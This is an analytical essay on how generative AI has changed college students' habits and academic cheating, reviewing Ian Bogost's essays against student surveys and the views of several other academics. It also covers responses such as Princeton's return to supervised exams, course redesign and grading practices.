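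Counts of disciplinary cases are also flawed, because they depend on teachers reporting students and colleges pursuing the reports. The number could fall simply because teachers had given up.

Bogost's interviews can't settle the question either. In August 2024 he had good grounds for saying that colleges were failing to deal with AI cheating, but weaker grounds for saying that students cheated more than they used to. Kang's figures were too imprecise to rule out a large rise in cheating.

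More recent reports from teachers are much closer to Bogost's title than to Kang's calm. Casey Cuny, a high-school English teacher for 23 years, told the Associated Press in 2025 that cheating was "off the charts" and the worst of his career. Joseph Reagle (2026), a professor who has tested Pangram, believes that at least half of his students are using AI inappropriately this autumn. In *Overwhelming Cheating*, Weinberg (2026) relays the case of an online course that began with 24 students. Seven dropped out on the first day, right after hearing there would be live oral exams, and four more did almost no work. The instructor reported 10 of the remaining 13 for cheating with AI, and three of those ten carried on after being told. Only three of the original 24 did the required work honestly.

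Weinberg says this may be an extreme example, and an online course gives students unusual freedom to cheat. But he has also heard of crushing amounts of AI cheating in classroom courses, even from professors who had tried to reduce the temptation. These are still estimates and stories from teachers, who are more likely to write about a bad term than an ordinary one.

Some institutions have acted without waiting for better data. Hendrick reports in *The Death of the University Degree* that Princeton's faculty voted in May 2026 to supervise all in-person exams, ending an honour system that had lasted 133 years. The vote shows how far trust has fallen at Princeton, but it doesn't address take-home work, where chatbots are easiest to use.

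### What AI does to learning

Teachers care about cheating partly because they expect students who hand off their work to learn less. Marks alone can't show whether teachers are right, because students choose whether to use AI. If those who rely on it get worse marks, AI may have held them back, or they may have turned to it because they were already struggling.

The effect probably also depends on how the student uses the chatbot. In Bogost's 2023 essay, the Pomona student who argued with ChatGPT about his thesis was getting something like practice, while the Florida student who used it for every assignment probably was not. A blanket ban on AI treats both uses the same way.

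Universities disagree about how much to worry about AI. In *Artificial Education*, Jill Lepore (2026) praises a report that an MIT committee of faculty, students and staff published in August. The committee worried most that many uses of AI "deprive students of the opportunity to learn", and it listed problem sets, take-home exams, office hours and study groups among the experiences at risk. Lepore, a historian at Harvard, contrasts this with her own university, where she says the dean of the college had recommended that teachers of writing-intensive classes encourage students to use AI.

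## August 2025 to 2026: AI as a student habit and the case for redesigning courses

*College Students Have Already Changed Forever* (Bogost, 2025), which The Atlantic published on 17 August, is about American students starting their final year that autumn, who had lived with ChatGPT since they were freshmen. Bogost's two earlier essays were mostly about cheating and the failure to police it. In this one he called AI "a habit", as common on campus as processed food or social media, and wrote that the transformation of college was "just about complete".

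Bogost's interviews persuaded him that many of his colleagues understood that chatbots threatened their courses but did not see how soon the threat would arrive, or how "utterly normal" AI had become for students. He expected the coming year to be a painful revelation for them. He had no survey of faculty to support this view, and several of the professors he interviewed had already changed their courses.

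### Why busy students use AI

The seniors Bogost interviewed in 2025 mostly wanted time for more achievements, whereas the student in the 2023 essay had wanted time for basketball. One of the seniors was Harrison Lieber, who studied economics and computer science at WashU. According to Articles of Education's *College Students Are Forever Changed* (2025), a slightly reworded copy of Bogost's 2025 essay, Lieber thought students don't want to cheat or to cheapen a degree that may be costing their families a small fortune. But they may have seven assignments due in five days, and a tool that makes the work ten times faster for the price of a large pizza. Lieber also thought the job market looked dismal, and he saw little point in spending much time on a course that wouldn't help him get a good job.

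Da'Juantay Wynter had two majors, had been president of the Association of Black Students and served on several campus committees. Those roles sometimes felt more urgent than his classwork, because events didn't take place if he neglected them. He always wrote his own essays, but he was comfortable having ChatGPT summarise readings when he was in a rush, which was often. He kept thinking that "AI can get this done in five seconds", even though he knew that it did the work less well and that he would learn less.

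Omar Abdelmoity sat on WashU's academic-integrity board. In almost every AI case he had seen, the student had enough time to write the paper but became stressed or preoccupied. Abdelmoity wanted to go to medical school, and he described applicants who believe that perfect grades and a good admissions test are no longer enough. They also want clinical hours, published research and a club to lead, so they look for ways to fit more in, which he called time shifting. He suspected that students at state universities, who are more likely to have several jobs and a family to look after, have even more reason to use AI.

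His account doesn't quite agree with Lieber's. If most students who cheat did have time for the paper, a lighter workload would not stop all of them. But a board sees only the students whom teachers catch and report, and those who use AI calmly and well may never come before it. All three men were also unusually busy students at a rich private university. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, found both motives among British undergraduates in general. Forty-seven percent said improving the quality of their work made them more likely to use AI, and 45 percent said the same of saving time.

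### What the surveys asked

Bogost wrote that almost two-thirds of Harvard undergraduates were using AI at least once a week by spring 2024. The figure comes from *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), which received 326 responses and kept the 273 from students who passed an attention check. Of these students, 87.5 percent used generative AI, and the survey asked only those users how often. If Bogost's figure is a share of users, then between 55 and 60 percent of the 273 students used it at least once a week.

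The Harvard question also covered use for any purpose, so it can't show how many students used AI on their coursework every week. The most common purpose was general questions, such as how a retirement account works. A survey of 634 students at Middlebury College in Vermont, conducted between December 2024 and February 2025, measured academic use. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, found that 82.5 percent of the students used AI for academic work, but only 37 percent did so at least a few times a week.

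Bogost's British figures come from *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025), a poll of 1,041 full-time undergraduates in December 2024. The 92 percent who used AI "in some fashion" could have used it for their studies, a job or a hobby. The same question in the follow-up survey a year later listed uses that included Google Translate and automatic YouTube captions. The 88 percent who had used generative AI to help with assessed work would suit Bogost's purpose better, and that figure makes nearly the same point. Bogost also reported that 40 percent thought AI content would get a good grade in their subject, but left out the 34 percent who disagreed.

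The error in his last figure is more serious. Bogost wrote that nearly one in five students had tested whether AI could earn a good grade "by using AI to complete their assignments". Freeman's summary says that 18 percent had put AI-generated text directly into their work, but the body of the same report describes this group as using edited AI-generated text. Stephenson and Armstrong give the 2025 figure for unedited text as 8 percent. Students were asked whether they had ever done this, so even those 8 percent may have pasted in only a paragraph, and only once. Students may also admit to less than they do.

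Bogost predicted that such numbers would only rise. Stephenson and Armstrong polled 1,054 students in December 2025, and most of their figures had risen. Use of AI for any purpose had reached 95 percent, and use for assessed work 94 percent. Twelve percent of students had put AI text directly into assessed work, four times the share two years earlier. But the share who used AI to generate text for any purpose fell from 64 to 56 percent. The researchers could not explain the drop but suggested that students might be moving to more specialised tools.

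Mark Carrigan, in *Universities have already been transformed by generative AI*, agrees with Bogost that universities should treat AI as something that has already happened, but he considers it dangerous to call the transformation complete. He argues that chatbots have become ubiquitous but not normal, because students and teachers have not settled which uses are acceptable. He notes that no more than two-thirds of the students in Freeman's survey approved of any single use. A year later, only 58 percent accepted even the most widely approved use, having AI explain a concept.

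The disagreement matters because, if student habits are already set, teachers can only adapt to them. Carrigan thinks the habits are still forming and that teachers can influence them by finding out how and why students use AI. He says a mixture of censoriousness and lack of curiosity has so far prevented this. The survey results fit his wording better than Bogost's. They also give him some reason to hurry, because the share of students deterred from using AI by the risk of an accusation fell from 53 to 42 percent in a year.

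### Supervised exams and moral appeals

Some of the professors Bogost spoke to were giving up online and take-home assignments. Kerri Tobin of Louisiana State University had her undergraduates do much more writing by hand in class, and Bogost heard similar plans all summer. In Abdelmoity's science courses, homework had begun to count for less and tests for more. Bogost accepted that such changes might help but worried that handwritten essays would make college feel even more old-fashioned and cut off from contemporary life.

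That complaint is about how students will feel, and it doesn't change the main advantage of the handwritten exam, which is that the teacher knows who wrote the answers. He may still be right about how students will feel. In the 2026 British survey, a few students complained that AI had made their exams or assignments harder and that they had received no extra support.

Classroom exams are only secure if somebody supervises them. Princeton had relied on students to report one another, but in May 2026 its faculty voted for supervision, with only one person opposed. Bonette (2026), in *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*, reports that students and professors had both asked for the change increasingly often over the previous six months. In a memo quoted in WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns*, Michael Gordin, the dean of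 the college, explained that other students can hardly see someone using AI on a small device. He added that those who did notice cheating were reluctant to report it openly because they feared their peers would expose or shame them online.

Since 1 July, instructors at Princeton have watched exams without interfering, noted anything suspicious and reported it to the student-run Honor Committee, which still decides the case. The committee can call them as eyewitnesses, which a board judging a take-home essay can almost never do. In a survey of 806 Princeton students, 50.1 percent favoured supervision and 44.9 percent opposed it.

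Annabel Rothschild, a computer scientist at Bard College, told Bogost that talking to students personally about social responsibility had worked better than blanket bans, and that they responded to her concerns about AI's environmental impact. Bogost thought it helped that she understood the technology and taught at a small, arts-focused college. Contractor and Reyes found more promise in bans. When they asked Middlebury students how likely they would be to use AI under different policies, an explicit prohibition lowered intended use by 39 percentage points. But these were stated intentions, and many students might behave differently the night before a deadline.

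### The cost of redesigning a course

Bogost wrote that redesigning what happens in the classroom was "the best, and perhaps the only, way out", because he did not think exams and appeals were enough. In 2023 he had mentioned course redesign mainly as one more thing that would exhaust everybody, and he still doubted that teachers had time for it.

His idea of a better course came largely from students. Lieber wanted projects that resemble work outside the university instead of tests and in-class essays. Students were less impressed by courses that added AI to make a dull subject seem current. Bogost suggested that well-designed projects would resist AI shortcuts, but he gave no example of one that had. A project students do on their own is still a take-home assignment, and a chatbot can write the report, so the teacher has to see some of the work as it happens or question the students about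 it afterwards.

Research universities give professors little reason to redesign their courses. Lieber recalled an introductory class in his first weeks, before ChatGPT existed, when he wondered why he was listening to a lecture the professor had apparently given every year for 30 years. He decided he was there to subsidise the professor's research. Bogost largely agreed, since faculty at these universities advance by winning grants, running laboratories and publishing papers, and sometimes neglect their teaching to do it. The Trump administration's cuts to research funding in 2025 gave them a more pressing worry, as laboratories laid off staff and some departments admitted fewer doctoral students. Bogost argued that professors had more to do and fewer resources to do it with, although he did not show how much teaching time the cuts had taken from professors without laboratories, such as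 historians.

Carrigan accepts that courses need to change but doubts that redesign can solve the problem, at least in Britain. He had helped run a 140-student course with process-based assessment. With so many students, the teachers could follow the process only through software. Each step then became a small written product, and a chatbot could produce some of those too.

Simple arithmetic supports Carrigan. If a teacher spent 15 minutes with each of 140 students on each of three drafts, the conversations alone would take 105 hours. Bogost asks "who has the time?", and a term without other duties could give a teacher time to plan a new course, but Carrigan's course would need those hours every time it ran. Carrigan concludes that without a different funding model, and so more staff for each student, redesign can only mitigate the damage.

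British universities have nevertheless changed their assessments. In the 2026 survey, 65 percent of students agreed that their assessments had changed a lot in response to AI. Stephenson and Armstrong write that some institutions are returning to traditional exams. Others set some assessments that exclude AI and some that require it. The students' answers don't show whether the new assessments are better than the old ones.

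### Bogost's careers course

Bogost had taught a course about AI that spring. WashU's *How AI will change your career* describes a weekly, one-credit class for about 100 students from all nine of the university's schools. Each week he interviewed a guest from a field such as law, medicine, publishing or biosecurity about how AI was affecting their work. "The assumption we made was: This is happening," he said, and he did not ask the students to be for or against AI.

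Some sessions led to older problems. A discussion of clinical medicine turned to electronic health records and how much bureaucratic work doctors do, and Bogost asked whether AI would improve the job or just create more paperwork. He had asked much the same about teachers when the first AI detectors appeared. He also said that whether a given use of AI was appropriate mattered less in the class than what it means to experiment with it.

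A one-credit series of conversations is much easier to run than a writing course, and it avoids the hard part of the redesign Bogost called for, which is grading work that a chatbot could have done. But it shows that he had stopped treating AI mainly as a disciplinary matter before he wrote the August essay.

### Grades and exact instructions

In November 2025 Bogost looked for causes that predate chatbots. He began "The Problem Isn't AI — It's Complacency", his contribution to a forum in The Chronicle of Higher Education, by wondering whether AI in the classroom was "a symptom of a broader ailment". That month he also published *Why Students Are Obsessed With 'Points Taken Off'* (Bogost, 2025), an Atlantic essay on grade inflation, after Harvard officials had reported that more than half of the university's grades were A's.

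He discussed the grades essay in a radio interview, Connecticut Public's *Are college students getting too many A's?* (2025). He said that students at the most selective universities have become better and may deserve more A's, and he rejected the idea that students are lazy or professors soft. About three-quarters of American faculty have no tenure, and their jobs can depend partly on evaluations by students, who like high grades. Families who pay up to $100,000 a year also expect something back. Accreditation, the system by which outside bodies approve universities to grant degrees, has also affected grading. For these reasons, he thought that simply giving more B's would fix very little.

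One of Bogost's observations in the interview, which was not about AI, bears on assignments that a chatbot can do. The biggest change he had noticed in more than 20 years of teaching was that students want to know exactly what they must do to get an A. He considered the question fair but said that answering it fully would spoil the exercise, because working out what the assignment calls for is part of it. He did not mention another drawback, which is that instructions precise enough to guarantee an A are also a good prompt for a chatbot.

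Jonathan Rees, a historian at Colorado State University–Pueblo, recommends more exact instructions as a defence. In *The AI Nuisance*, written for the American Association of University Professors, he replies to the editors of the Chronicle forum, who had called ChatGPT's release a clear inflection point for higher education. Rees considers ChatGPT a nuisance that a few adjustments can handle. He requires midterm essays to include important terms from his lectures, has students underline their thesis, and limits the sources for research papers to a particular database or website. He also marks more strictly, so bland, competent prose that might once have earned a C now fails.

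History supports Rees's warning against panic. Enthusiasts promised in the 1990s that online courses would transform universities, and said the same of massive open online courses in 2012, yet campus teaching went on much as before. His way of marking also avoids the problem of proof that had defeated integrity boards, because a teacher who grades an essay on its merits does not need to establish who wrote it, and a student can't dispute that a required element is missing.

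But Rees's method relies on chatbots writing badly, and he expected their prose to improve little. A student can paste the whole assignment, lecture terms included, into a chatbot and ask for a clear thesis. If the result is good, Rees would have to give it a good grade, even though the student may have learned nothing. The comparison with earlier fashions is also weaker than it looks, because universities could decide how far to adopt online courses, whereas students took up chatbots on their own. Rees and Bogost agree more than the names they give the technology suggest, since both blame much of the trouble on how universities behave. Rees thinks the greatest nuisance is administrators who push AI on their faculty.

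### Four small colleges

Bogost found some hope outside research universities. In November 2025 he visited Amherst, Davidson, Smith and Vassar, four elite liberal-arts colleges. Such colleges are small and mainly undergraduate, and their faculty's main job is teaching. *The Accidental Winners of the War on Higher Ed* (Bogost, 2026), published on 29 January, is mostly about why such colleges are less exposed to pressure from Washington, but one part covers AI.

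The two obstacles to redesign that he described in August are smaller at these colleges. Amherst has no doctoral students, so its professors do not need grants to support them and are freer to focus on undergraduates. It is also less vulnerable to research cuts. In 2024 it received about $3 million in federal research grants, while WashU received $731 million from the National Institutes of Health alone.

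Small classes also help. Some at Amherst or Davidson have only a handful of students, and Bogost thought it would not be easy to pass work through a chatbot when the professor knows everyone in the room. Carina Cole, a Vassar student, told him that people there were more likely to ask one another for help than to turn to technology. Bogost found people at the small colleges more willing to think AI through, which he regarded as the purpose of a liberal education, whereas most people he had met at research universities wanted either to banish it or to embrace it.

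His example was Nina Worley, a Davidson student who had so far avoided AI because she had not decided what made her comfortable with it. She said "everyone's wrestling with it," and she and her roommates discussed what the rules should be, such as whether it was all right to have AI write emails, and if so why.

Bogost admitted that these colleges hardly had AI under control. Davidson takes its honour code very seriously, yet a professor there told him that AI had led to more violations. Worley herself said, "I'm holding on for dear life."

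The visits are weak evidence that small colleges handle AI better. Bogost went on campus tours, which colleges design to attract applicants, and the same Davidson professor introduced him to Worley and to the student-body president. People chosen this way are likely to be thoughtful wherever they study. Bogost had also spent 25 years in higher education, much of it at research universities, and only a few weeks on the tour, so he knew far more about the failings of places like his own than about those of small colleges.

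The Middlebury survey is a useful check because Middlebury is a selective liberal-arts college with only about 2,800 students. In the survey, 82.5 percent of students used AI for academic work, close to the rates that Contractor and Reyes cite from other universities. Use ranged from 54 percent among literature students to 87 percent in the natural sciences, so a student's subject may matter more than the size of the college. The researchers also separated tasks in which AI helps students do the work, such as explaining a concept, from those in which it does the work for them. On average, 56 percent of AI users had used it for a given task of the first kind and 45 percent for one of the second. Students handed work over to AI despite small classes, though the survey can't show whether they would have handed over more at a large university.

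Bogost wrote that he might rather see his own daughter attend one of these colleges than a research university like his. That may be good advice for a family that has the choice. The wealthiest of these colleges cost up to $100,000 a year before financial aid, and a year group may have fewer than 500 students. A British department teaching 140 students in a single course can't copy their staffing.
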